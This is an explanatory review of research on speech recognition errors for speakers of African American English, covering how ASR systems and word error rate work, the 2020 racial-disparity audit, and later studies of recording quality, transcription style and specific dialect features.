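# Speech recognition errors for African American English speakers and older speakers, and their effects on users

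## How speech recognition works and how its errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that converts speech into written words. Voice assistants, dictation programs, video captions, call centers and tools that draft medical notes all use it. Its accuracy varies from speaker to speaker. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, review studies in which systems made more errors on African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that published studies disagree on whether older adults get better or worse transcripts than younger ones.

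### From sound wave to text

Suppose someone tells a phone, "he be working at the store". In African American English, the uninflected "be" marks something he does regularly. The sentence lasts about two seconds, and the microphone records it as a wave of changing air pressure. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, an OpenAI system that stores 16,000 measurements of that wave per second, so the sentence becomes 32,000 numbers. The software then moves a 25-millisecond window along the recording in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands at each step. The result is a spectrogram, in effect a picture about 200 columns wide.

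Turning those columns into words takes two kinds of knowledge. An acoustic model maps sound to speech sounds or characters. A language model judges which word sequences are likely. Older "hybrid" systems keep the two as separate components, linked by a pronunciation dictionary, and search for the word sequence with the best combined score:

score = log P(sound, given the words) + α · log P(words) + β · (number of words)

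The weight α sets how much the language model counts, and β corrects a tendency toward transcripts that are too short or too long. With a high α, the system can choose a likely phrase over one that fits the sound better. "He became" is much more common in written English than "he be", so a language model built on written English favors "became" whatever the speaker said. Mojarad and Tang cite a similar error from earlier work, in which "be comin'" is transcribed as "became", which changes the tense.

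### Three designs now in use

Most current systems no longer separate the two parts so clearly. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) sort these systems by the source of their information about language.

The simplest design converts sound directly to characters, without a language model. The standard example is *wav2vec 2.0*, built at Facebook by Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020). It first trains on recordings without transcripts, with about half of the time steps masked, and learns to pick out the missing sound units from among decoys. It then trains on transcribed speech using a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The network outputs a letter, a word boundary or a blank for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks leaves the text.

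Such a system spells words as they sound. When trained on only ten minutes of transcribed speech, it wrote "could" as "coud" and "know" as "now", and its word error rate (roughly, errors as a share of the words spoken) on clean audiobook recordings was 38.3%. Adding a separate language model cut that to 5.0%. Training on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks mostly fixed the spelling problem and lowered the error rate on audiobooks to about 2% without any language model. But when Ginjala and colleagues tested the large version on spoken commands recorded on phones, its error rate was 32%, which they attributed to the mismatch between training and test recordings.

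Whisper uses the second design, the encoder-decoder. An encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of numerical summaries, and a decoder produces the transcript piece by piece, based on the audio and the text already produced. Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". Whisper has no separate language model. The decoder learns which words are likely in English from the transcripts in its training data, which consists of 680,000 hours of audio with text from the internet. Early versions tended to insert plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many web transcripts include names. The team removed that behavior with further training. As those names show, this kind of decoder can produce fluent text with no basis in the recording, an error known as hallucination.

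In the third design the decoder is a large language model (LLM) that has already learned from huge amounts of text before it receives any audio. Saon, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *Granite-speech*, describe IBM's version. An acoustic encoder processes the sound, an adapter compresses the result and converts it into the kind of input the LLM accepts, and the LLM produces the words. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement of encoder, projector and LLM. In symbols, with x for the audio, E for the encoder, A for the adapter and q for the instruction to transcribe:

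H = A(E(x)),  P(transcript) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, H, q)

Each new piece of text yₜ depends on the compressed audio H and on all the text already produced. Granite-Speech compresses audio to ten vectors per second for its LLM, and Qwen3-ASR to about twelve, so the two-second sentence about the store becomes 20 to 25 vectors.

Saon and colleagues measured their encoder's error rate with and without the LLM. Adding the LLM lowered the rate from 14.5% to 9.5% on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and by more than half, from 4.6% to 2.1%, on company earnings calls. On meetings recorded with a distant microphone, it fell only from 31.0% to 27.6%, which suggests that knowledge of language helps less when the audio is poor. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections for training language models, so there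 is reason to suspect that an LLM decoder would bias transcripts of AAE toward mainstream wording, though only tests on real speech can show whether it does.

Older designs remain in use alongside the newest one. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking that listed 86 models in March 2026, includes CTC systems, encoder-decoders and LLM-based systems. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (September 2026) describes a small CTC model. A companion version with extra training data came within 0.7% of the leaderboard's most accurate model, which uses an LLM. LLM-based systems are also starting to do more than transcribe. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes optional "polishing" of the transcript. Users may well want this, but it makes a correct transcript harder to define.

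### Word error rate

The usual measure of accuracy is word error rate (WER). Scoring software lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript made by a person, using the alignment that needs the fewest changes, and counts three kinds of difference: substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Lower is better. Suppose the system returns "he became working the store":

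| Reference | he | be | working | at | the | store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System** | he | became | working | – | the | store |
| **Error** | | substitution | | deletion | | |

Two errors in six words give a WER of 33%. WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but don't add to N. If a speaker says "call mom" and the system produces "thanks for watching the video", the two substitutions and three insertions make five errors against two reference words, a WER of 250%. Herron and colleagues found speakers in one test set whose average WER was above 100%, and they recommend checking such outliers before comparing groups.

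WER counts every word alike. If a speaker says "he be working at the store", the transcripts "he be working at a store" and "he is working at the store" each contain one substitution and score 17%. The first changes almost nothing, while the second turns the man's regular job into something he is doing right now. Harmless spelling choices can add as many errors as real mistakes, or more. Writing "gonna" as "going to", an example from *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), counts as two errors because one word becomes two. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, compared several measures with people's judgments of English transcripts and found that WER agreed with them least. Counting wrong characters instead of wrong words did better, and the best versions of a measure that compares meaning did better still. A lower WER also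 does not always help the software that uses the transcript afterward, according to *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026). Researchers keep using WER because it is simple and easy to reproduce, and nearly every comparison between groups of speakers depends on it.

Testers usually standardize the reference transcript and the system's output before scoring. This step alone can change the results substantially, which makes the transcript a less reliable basis for counting errors than it seems. On several test sets, Radford and colleagues saw WER drop by up to 50% once their software stopped counting differences such as the spacing of contractions. They also warn that standardization rules may favor the system whose output testers used to develop them.

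Human transcribers can disagree about what a speaker said, and standardizing the transcripts cannot settle this. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of ten hours of interviews with AAE speakers, one by linguists and three from commercial services. When scored against one another as if one were a machine's output, the human transcripts differed by 10% to 20% WER. The largest share of the differences came from whether transcribers kept fillers, repetitions and false starts. The next largest came from grammar, where one transcript had an AAE form and another a mainstream one. The WER of the two ASR systems in the study rose or fell by 5% depending on which human transcript served as the reference.

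The way a human transcriber writes down AAE speech can raise or lower a system's measured error rate. If the transcriber changes "he be working" to "he is working" in the reference transcript, a system that makes the same change gets a perfect score, while a system that transcribes the speaker's actual words is counted as making an error. A difference of a few percentage points between two groups of speakers therefore means little unless we know who wrote the reference transcripts and what instructions they followed.

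### African American English, race and accent

AAE is a variety of English with its own rules of pronunciation and grammar, which are as strict as those of any other variety. Speakers may leave out "is" or "are", but not "was" or "were", and only where mainstream English would allow a contraction. Mojarad and Tang trace AAE to the contact that enslaved Africans and their descendants had with speakers of British dialects, African languages and, in some cases, creoles. African Americans speak it in many parts of the United States, from Atlanta and the Mississippi Delta to New York and California, with regional differences but a shared core. Many Black Americans do not speak AAE, and many who do use more of its features in some settings than in others.

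Race, dialect and accent are separate. Race is a social category, which speakers report themselves in most speech data. A dialect is a pattern of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, and an accent is the pronunciation alone. A speech recognition system receives only sound, so race can affect its output only through something audible, such as dialect, voice or the quality of the recording. Herron and colleagues point to a 2020 audit by Koenecke and colleagues in which error rates for Black speakers from Rochester, New York, were comparable to those for white speakers.

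Studies often use one of these categories in place of another, mostly because of which labels are available. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) grouped speakers by skin tone because its recordings already had that label, and acknowledged that skin tone may matter less for speech than for images. Ginjala and colleagues tested ethnicity on one dataset and accent on another. The second dataset puts all American speakers in a single "US" accent group, so the results for any AAE speakers are averaged with everyone else's. Papers also make different claims about the same result, and those claims suggest different remedies. Ginjala and colleagues report that the 2020 audit found roughly double the error rate for Black speakers, while Mojarad and Tang report that it found double the rate for AAE speakers.

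### CORAAL and Fair-Speech

Two public collections supply much of the American evidence. The older is *The Corpus of Regional African American Language* (CORAAL; Kendall and Farrington, 2023), which is free for noncommercial use. It holds about 160 hours of interviews, recorded between 1966 and 2019, with 222 main speakers from places that include Washington, Detroit, Atlanta, Rochester and the small town of Princeville, North Carolina. The speakers talk at length and in their own way, so researchers can use CORAAL to test how well a system recognizes AAE in real conversation. The transcripts keep AAE grammar as spoken but use standard spelling, so "tes'" appears as "test" and anyone studying such pronunciations has to go back to the audio.

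CORAAL has no white speakers, so comparing error rates by race requires a second collection of recordings. That collection will have different interviewers, topics and microphones, and these differences may account for part of any gap in error rates. CORAAL's recordings from the 1960s also have sound quality problems unrelated to dialect.

The Fair-Speech dataset avoids the need for a second collection. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands, averaging seven seconds each. The speakers reported their own ethnicity, age, gender, first language and economic status; 180 identified as Black and 124 as white. The transcripts went through several rounds of checking, and an expert who reviewed a sample of 200 estimated the remaining error at 1.47%.

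Accounts differ on what these speakers did. Ginjala and colleagues write that all the speakers read the same sentences, which would mean that any difference in WER comes from the sound or the system. Veliche and colleagues write that speakers got a broad prompt, such as how they would search for a song, and answered in their own words. The words and their difficulty can therefore differ between groups.

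Fair-Speech has no dialect labels, so researchers can use it to measure a gap between Black and white speakers but not to tell whether AAE causes it. Its Black speakers are also disproportionately men, which complicates comparisons by gender. The dataset offers almost nothing on old age, because Meta recruited so few people over 65 that it left them out of the published groups. The oldest group is 46 to 65.

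## Error rates for Black and white speakers, and the dispute over their cause

Much of the debate about race and speech recognition goes back to an audit that researchers at Stanford and Georgetown published in March 2020. They tested five companies' systems on interviews with Black and white Americans and found almost twice as many errors for the Black speakers. The dispute since then has been over how much of that difference comes from African American English, and how much comes from differences in recording equipment and transcribers between the two collections of interviews used in the audit.

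### Caption studies before the audit

*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017), one of the first two studies of automatic captions, used 80 "accent tag" videos, in which people say where they are from and read out words whose pronunciation varies by region, such as "caramel", "pecan" and "lawyer". The speakers were eight men and eight women from each of five places: California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. A trained listener checked the captions by hand. They contained more errors for Scots than for Americans or New Zealanders, and more for women than for men. The speakers read single words, so a language model had no context to use. The speakers did not report their race, and Tatman chose not to guess it.

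*Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech across four American dialects and, this time, by race. YouTube's error rates differed by race and were lowest for white speakers. Bing's rates also differed, but the differences could have been due to chance. The earlier gap between women and men on YouTube did not reappear, an early sign that results for gender depend heavily on who is in the sample.

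### The 2020 audit

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Black speakers came from CORAAL interviews in Washington, DC, in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a small and almost entirely African American town in North Carolina. The white speakers came from Voices of California, a Stanford interview project, and lived in Sacramento or in rural Humboldt County.

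The team cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. A statistical model used the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip to estimate how likely a clip was to come from a Black speaker, and the team paired clips with nearly equal estimates across the two collections. That left 2,141 clips from 73 Black speakers and the same number from 42 white speakers, 19.8 hours of audio in all. The speakers' average age was 45. Herron and colleagues object that the team balanced age and gender separately but not in combination, so one group could still contain more older men, for example.

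Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%, perhaps because it transcribed the audio as it arrived. Every company's error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers.

Black men had the highest error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. Among white speakers, the gap between men and women was smaller, at 21% and 17%. Earlier research had also found somewhat more errors for men in conversation, probably because men tend to speak more informally, with shortened pronunciations and more false starts. That does not explain why the gap was so much larger among Black speakers.

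Koenecke and colleagues considered a transcript unusable if its WER was above 50%. By that standard, 23% of the clips from Black speakers produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the clips from white speakers. The 50% threshold is a judgment, but the share of transcripts above it is a better guide than the average WER to how often a user would have to give up on a transcript.

Error rates also varied widely from place to place:

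| Place | Speakers | Median WER | AAE features per word | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 | cassette tape, 2004 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 | digital, 2016 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 | digital, 2016 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 18% | not measured | digital, 2014 |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 15% | not measured | digital, 2017 |

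The median error rate for Rochester was only slightly above Sacramento's. If race alone determined the error rate, Black speakers in Rochester should have had about the same rate as those in Washington. To find out why they did not, a linguist listened to 150 clips, 50 from each of the three eastern sites, and marked every feature of AAE pronunciation and grammar. Dialect density is the number of these features divided by the number of words. In the 13-word sentence "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name", the linguist counted five features, including the missing plural "-s" on "name", for a density of 0.38.

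The three places ranked in the same order by dialect density as by error rate, and clips with more AAE features tended to have more errors. Density was also higher for Black men (0.13) than for Black women (0.096), which may account for part of the gender gap. Because the sample included only 13 speakers from Rochester, Koenecke and colleagues could not tell whether the pattern reflects the places or just the people sampled. Still, the pattern fits an explanation based on dialect much better than one based on race itself.

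### Grammar or pronunciation

Koenecke and colleagues then asked which part of the software was failing. An unsuitable language model would cause errors with the words and grammar of AAE, and an unsuitable acoustic model would cause errors with its sounds.

They first checked vocabulary, because a system cannot transcribe a word missing from its vocabulary. They listed every word that appeared in each system's output and measured how much of the interviews that list covered. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words that Black speakers said and 98.6% of the words that white speakers said. The other systems gave similar results, so missing words could not explain the gap.

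The next test used perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. For a text of N words x₁ … x_N,

perplexity = exp( −1/(N−1) · Σᵢ₌₂ᴺ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next words the model has to choose from. If the model gives every word in the text a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. A lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict.

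The companies' language models were not available, so the team used three public ones. The Black speakers' words were easier to predict with all three. Perplexity, which is lower when words are easier to predict, was 115 for Black speakers and 153 for white speakers with Transformer-XL, 52 and 68 with GPT, and 45 and 55 with GPT-2. Part of the reason is that the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651, compared with 6,280 for the white speakers), and a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict.

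The same models did worse on AAE grammar itself. The team measured perplexity on sentences in which a Black speaker had left out a form of "be", both as spoken and with the missing word added. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". It was 570 for "where they from" and 20 for "where are they from". One pair scored almost the same, with 54 for "we able to fight for the cause" and 51 for "we're able to fight for the cause".

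These results are compatible because AAE grammar was rare in the clips. The linguist found an average of 3.5 pronunciation features per clip but only 0.5 grammatical features. A language model could therefore do badly on sentences such as "he a pastor" without much effect on the overall error rate. The perplexity test is good evidence that language models did not cause most of the average gap. However, the sentences without "be" suggest that the models do not handle AAE grammar fairly, and the perplexity test is only weak evidence that they do.

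In the last and most direct test, the team searched the interviews for word sequences that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the" or "and my mother was a". It found 206 matched phrases of five to eight words. Because the words were identical, a language model should rate them as equally likely for both speakers. The error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, averaging 19% across the five companies, against 10% for the white speakers. The gap was about 10 percentage points, compared with 16 in the full sample, but error rates were lower for both groups and the ratio barely changed.

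Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap arose mainly in the acoustic models, which had trouble with pronunciation, rhythm or pitch. They inferred that the likely reason was too little training audio from Black speakers, but the paper contains no evidence about the companies' training data.

The test with identical phrases shows that differences in sound are enough to produce a large gap. Grammar may still contribute, because phrases that both groups said word for word seldom contain distinctive features of AAE grammar. Mojarad and Tang cite work on Dutch and Mandarin in which differences in pronunciation explained only a fraction of the gaps between groups of speakers. The differences in sound may also not come from accent alone, since the matched phrases came from two collections, and microphones and rooms affect the sound that reaches the software.

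### Recording equipment

Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Interviewers in Princeville had used cassette tape, while those at the other four sites had used digital recorders. The team kept only interviews with generally good audio and judged that the remaining differences were unlikely to affect the main results. Human transcribers had marked a passage as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL clips, against 11% of the Californian ones, which suggests that the CORAAL audio was somewhat harder to make out even for people. Leaving out the questionable clips hardly changed the results.

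Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, examined the effect of equipment directly. They ran Whisper on a later and larger release of CORAAL. Whisper's WER on short passages from Princeville, North Carolina, was 56%, about double the 25% to 27% for two sites in Georgia, which is close to North Carolina in history and location.

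They then tested Whisper on 316 passages from *This Side of the River*, a documentary film that contains interviews with Princeville residents about everyday subjects, recorded with professional equipment. Whisper's WER was 29%, close to the results for Georgia. This suggests that the cassette recordings, more than the way people in Princeville speak, explain why the town's error rate was so much higher than that of the rest of CORAAL.

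The comparison is only suggestive. People may speak more carefully for a film crew than for a linguist, and Li and colleagues call for further work on speaking style. The film is also on YouTube, and Whisper was trained on audio collected online, which may have included the film.

Li and colleagues also found that the language in Princeville differs from that at the other sites. They trained small language models on the transcripts from each place and measured how well each model predicted the transcripts from the others. Princeville was usually the hardest to predict, with perplexities between 9.0 and 13.8, against 6.7 to 10.7 for the other places. The town had both unusual language and old recordings, so anyone who analyzes only one of these factors will attribute the effects of both to it. Li and colleagues call this "confounding by provenance," meaning that a recording's origin determines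 both its dialect and its sound quality.

The objection weakens the 2020 audit's evidence that errors rise with dialect density. Koenecke and colleagues fitted a single line through the clips from all three eastern sites, and Princeville had both the highest error rate and the highest dialect density. Poor audio from Princeville may have made that line steeper than it should be.

This objection weakens the main finding much less. More than half of the Black speakers were from Washington, where the interviews were recorded digitally in 2016. Their median WER was 31%, well above the medians for both places in California. The 2020 audit did not use the older set of Washington interviews, recorded on tape, that Whisper transcribed poorly in the later study. The comparison between Washington and Rochester does not involve tape either, and the place with more AAE features again had more errors.

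Digital recordings can still have poor audio, however. Whisper also did poorly on interviews from Manhattan's Lower East Side, which were recorded digitally but without a separate microphone for the interviewee. Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so we cannot tell from their study how much smaller the racial gap would have been with equal equipment.

Regional accents could also explain some of the gap, because all the Black speakers in the audit lived in the East and all the white speakers in California. Koenecke and colleagues replied that errors correlated with AAE features, and that Sacramento and Humboldt County, though very different places, had similar error rates. This makes a regional explanation less likely, but they agreed that a better test would compare Black and white speakers from the same region.

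### Transcription style

Different teams also wrote the reference transcripts for the two collections, so style differences like those Heuser and colleagues measured may have affected the audit. Whisper tends to leave out fillers, repetitions and false starts. When the reference transcript includes them, as CORAAL's does, these omissions count as deletion errors, even though they in effect tidy up the text. The transcription company Rev has its own system, which produced transcripts close to those of Rev's human transcribers because it had learned from people who followed the same style guide.

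That guide tells transcribers to use "English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". The two parts of this instruction conflict for AAE, because schools often teach that AAE grammar is wrong. A system that follows Rev's habits could therefore be marked wrong on AAE grammar when scored against CORAAL's transcripts, which would not happen with white speakers of mainstream English.

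The 2020 audit eliminated some of these differences by removing fillers and hesitation marks from all transcripts and standardizing spellings such as "gonna" and "aks", but its published rules do not mention repeated words. Even if the 5% shift that Heuser and colleagues found between reference transcripts means percentage points, it is less than a third of the audit's 16-point gap. The full shift would apply to that gap only if the Californian transcripts had no similar effect, which Heuser and colleagues could not check because they had no white speakers.

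On phrases that both groups said word for word, such as "and my mother was a", the error rate for Black speakers was still double that for white speakers. Transcribers have little room to vary how they write such phrases, so transcription style may have enlarged the gap in the audit but is unlikely to have created it.

### Speech collected the same way for every group

Comparing Black and white speakers within a single collection of recordings answers both objections better. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. Their recordings came from a collection called Pacific Northwest English, for which University of Washington linguists interviewed long-term residents of Washington State. All the speakers therefore come from one region, and the recordings are of consistently high quality.

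The team selected 16 people, two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, white, Mexican American (the paper's term is "ChicanX") and Yakama, a Native American people of the region. Each person read a list of words in the frame "write ___ today", so everyone said nearly the same thing, which limited differences in grammar and transcription style. In 2022, the team ran about four hours of these recordings through four commercial systems.

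Average WER was 20% for the African American speakers and 15% for the white speakers. It was higher still for the Mexican American speakers, at 23%, and 21% for the Yakama speakers. The results by company can be set beside those for the identical phrases in the 2020 audit:

| Company | Phrases, Black speakers | Phrases, white speakers | Word lists, Black speakers | Word lists, white speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
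| Apple | 28% | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 26% | 16% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | not tested | not tested |

The word lists again show a gap, but it is smaller and less consistent. Apple and Google made many more errors for the African American speakers, Amazon made slightly more, and IBM made the same number per hundred words for both groups. Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, which IBM's result contradicts. They also report that the differences between groups are statistically significant, but each group had only four people, so one or two speakers who were hard to understand could move an average by several points. Herron and colleagues give a rule of thumb that reliably detecting even a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group.

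Scott and colleagues conclude that pronunciation, rather than vocabulary or grammar, drives the gap. Their recordings support a role for pronunciation, since the gap appears even when speakers in the same region say the same words. But a word list cannot test whether vocabulary or grammar also contributes, because it gives speakers no opportunity to choose their own words or use AAE grammar. It may also understate the effect of pronunciation, because people use fewer dialect features when they read a list than when they talk, as the team acknowledges.

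In a study of tutoring software, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) also found that recognition was less accurate for Black tutors than for white ones, and they too thought acoustic differences were the likely reason. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025), where the team works, describes the system as 24% less accurate for Black speakers.

Meta's Fair-Speech test set offers far more speakers than the Pacific Northwest study, and Herron and colleagues used it to find out which of the apparent gaps between groups are real. They ran the recordings through three models, a medium-sized Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, after removing noisy recordings and extreme outliers. They calculated an average for each speaker first, so that talkative people would not count for more, and then expressed each group's result relative to everyone's:

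relative error = 100 × (WER of the group − WER of all speakers) / WER of all speakers

In the first results, men had roughly twice the error rate of women, a much larger difference than most other studies have found. Speakers aged 31 to 45 did worse than both younger and older adults, although voices change little in middle age. Native speakers of English did slightly worse than average, while several groups of non-native speakers did better. Herron and colleagues suspected that these odd results reflected other differences between the groups, such as the high share of Black speakers among the men.

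They therefore repeated the comparison among people who were alike in every other recorded trait. To isolate gender, for example, they compared men and women of the same ethnicity, age group, first language and economic status. They did this for every combination of those traits with enough people, then tested whether one gender consistently had the higher error rate. The age gap disappeared, and so did the gender gap, because the gender with the higher error rate varied between combinations. Ethnicity was the only trait that still made a statistically significant difference. Black speakers had higher error rates than comparable speakers of other ethnicities, and white speakers had lower ones.

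First language mattered less than the raw figures had suggested. When Herron and colleagues divided native English speakers by ethnicity, Black native speakers had the highest error rate in all three models, which explained the poor result for native speakers as a whole. White speakers had the lowest rate among native speakers, though not always by a statistically significant margin.

This is stronger evidence than the 2020 audit in one respect, because differences between two interview projects cannot explain the result. The evidence on gender is weaker. The 593 people are spread over so many combinations that many groups are small, so the lack of a consistent difference between men and women does not prove that none exists. In the 2020 audit, Black men had much higher error rates than Black women. One possible reason for the contrast is that the Black men in that audit used more AAE features,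 which are more likely to occur in a long interview than in a voice command of a few seconds.

People recorded for the same project can still be in noisier or quieter rooms. Citing Li and colleagues' objection, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, estimated how loud the speech in each Fair-Speech recording was relative to the background noise. After they subtracted the variation in WER that this could explain, error rates still differed by ethnicity in all 34 combinations of model and compression setting. The ratio between the highest and lowest groups' error rates grew by 15% on average, so differences in background noise had made the gap look slightly smaller.

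The 34 results are not independent, because they all come from the same recordings and the same family of models. The group with the lowest error rate was also usually not white. In the paper's main example, the highest and lowest error rates are those of Black and Asian speakers. The noise estimate does not capture echo or distortion, so rooms and microphones could still have some effect. That effect would have to be one that affects Black speakers' recordings in particular and does not show up in the noise estimate at all. This is possible, but much less plausible than the cassette tapes were as an explanation for Princeville's results.

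## Features of African American English that cause errors

AAE differs in many ways from Mainstream American English, the variety that most US broadcasters and schools use, but researchers have measured how only a few of these differences affect speech recognition. Most of the work concerns one feature of pronunciation, consonant cluster reduction, and two of grammar, the null copula (a missing "is" or "are") and habitual "be". In the 2020 audit, a test with identical phrases suggested that pronunciation was the main problem. Later studies of single features suggest a larger role for grammar. Utterances with a null copula have many more errors than utterances with the verb, while a dropped consonant has little effect on the recognition of other words.

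### The rules, and the errors they lead to

Consonant cluster reduction means dropping the last consonant of a group at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes" and "cold" like "col". In the research that Mojarad and Tang review, speakers do this more often before a consonant ("firs' place") than before a vowel ("first area"). They also do it more often when the group is part of the base word, as in "wind", than when it includes a past-tense ending, as in "guessed". Speakers of other varieties of English also reduce clusters, but at different rates.

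When a speaker drops a consonant from a word, the acoustic model has less sound to identify it by, and the shorter form resembles more other words. Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, note that 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten", differ by a single sound from "tes" ("test" without its final consonant). When the dropped consonant is a past-tense ending, the shortened form is often also a word. "Paced" without its last sound is "pace", and only the rest of the sentence can show which one the speaker meant.

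The null copula is the absence of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "she happy" or "they walking too fast". It occurs only where mainstream English allows a contraction, so AAE speakers keep the verb in "I know where she is", which can't be shortened to "I know where she's". Because "they're" and "they" sound similar, a system relies heavily on which word sequences are likely to choose between them. The audit's scores for "he a pastor" showed that language models assign much lower probabilities to sentences without the verb. A system that relies on such a model may therefore add a verb that the speaker did not say.

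In African American English, habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) gives the example "I be in my office by 7:30", which means that the speaker is usually there by then. Mainstream English uses uninflected "be" mostly in commands or after words such as "will", "might" or "to". A language model trained on mainstream text will therefore favor "I'll be in my office by 7:30", which changes the meaning from a habit to a plan for one day.

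### A missing verb and a dropped consonant compared

Speakers often use several features in one sentence, and an error on one word can remove context that would have helped the system recognize the next. In a 2026 paper, Mojarad and Tang tested whether cluster reduction and the null copula make each other's effects worse. They used 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers across all eight parts of CORAAL. An utterance is a stretch of speech between pauses, so it may be only part of a sentence. Each contained a word whose final cluster the speaker could reduce, a place where AAE allows speakers to omit "is" or "are", or both.

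Null copulas are visible in CORAAL's transcripts. Mojarad and Tang combined existing annotations with their own and trained a text classifier to find more examples, which they checked by hand. The transcripts' standard spelling hides reduced clusters, so the team looked for them with a forced aligner, software that matches a known transcript to the recording. Given two pronunciations of "test", the aligner picks the one that better matches the recording.

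The team ran the recordings through five systems. Two came from Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for hybrid systems with separate acoustic and language models. The others were two sizes of wav2vec 2.0, both used without a language model, and the smallest English version of Whisper.

| System | Overall WER | Added by a null copula (points) | Added by a reduced cluster (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, trained on 250 hours | 56.4% | 9.7 | 1.3 |
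| Kaldi, trained on 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 11.7 | 2.7 |

The null copula figures compare 1,131 utterances without the verb to 1,575 with it, none of which contained a reducible cluster. All five differences are far too large to be due to chance. The cluster figures are much less reliable. An utterance with three reducible words was counted three times, and when Mojarad and Tang counted each utterance once, only the large wav2vec 2.0 model still showed a significant effect, of two to three points.

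Cluster reduction had a clear effect on how accurately systems transcribed the word itself. In utterances without a copula, the odds of an exact transcription were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the full cluster. The effect was largest for Kaldi and smallest for Whisper. If a system transcribed 60% of reduced words correctly, for example, doubling the odds would raise that to 75% for words with the full cluster.

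For the 2,439 utterances where both features could occur, the team compared two statistical models. In simplified form, with c = 1 for a reduced cluster and v = 1 for a missing verb, the fuller one is

WER = a + b·c + d·v + e·(c × v) + adjustments for speaker, age, gender and number of clusters

The value of e is zero if the two effects simply add together, and positive if each feature makes the other more harmful. The estimates of e for the five systems were all between −1 and −3 points, and none differed reliably from zero. Given the margins of error, the combined effect could be anywhere from about eight points smaller than the sum to four points larger.

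This result alone is weak evidence that the effects add up, because b was close to zero, and a feature with almost no effect on the score can hardly compound with another. The analysis of single words is more informative. In all five systems, a missing verb elsewhere in the utterance lowered the odds of transcribing the cluster word exactly. Reducing the cluster lowered those odds in every system except Whisper, and neither effect depended on the other. One of the study's 30 tests for compounding was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce.

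The larger or better-trained version of each system had a lower overall WER but a larger null copula effect. Whisper tiny had by far the fewest errors overall, yet a null copula raised its average error rate by about 40%. The study tested no Whisper model larger than Whisper tiny, which has 39 million parameters, and no system with an LLM decoder, so the figures cannot be extrapolated to the most accurate current systems.

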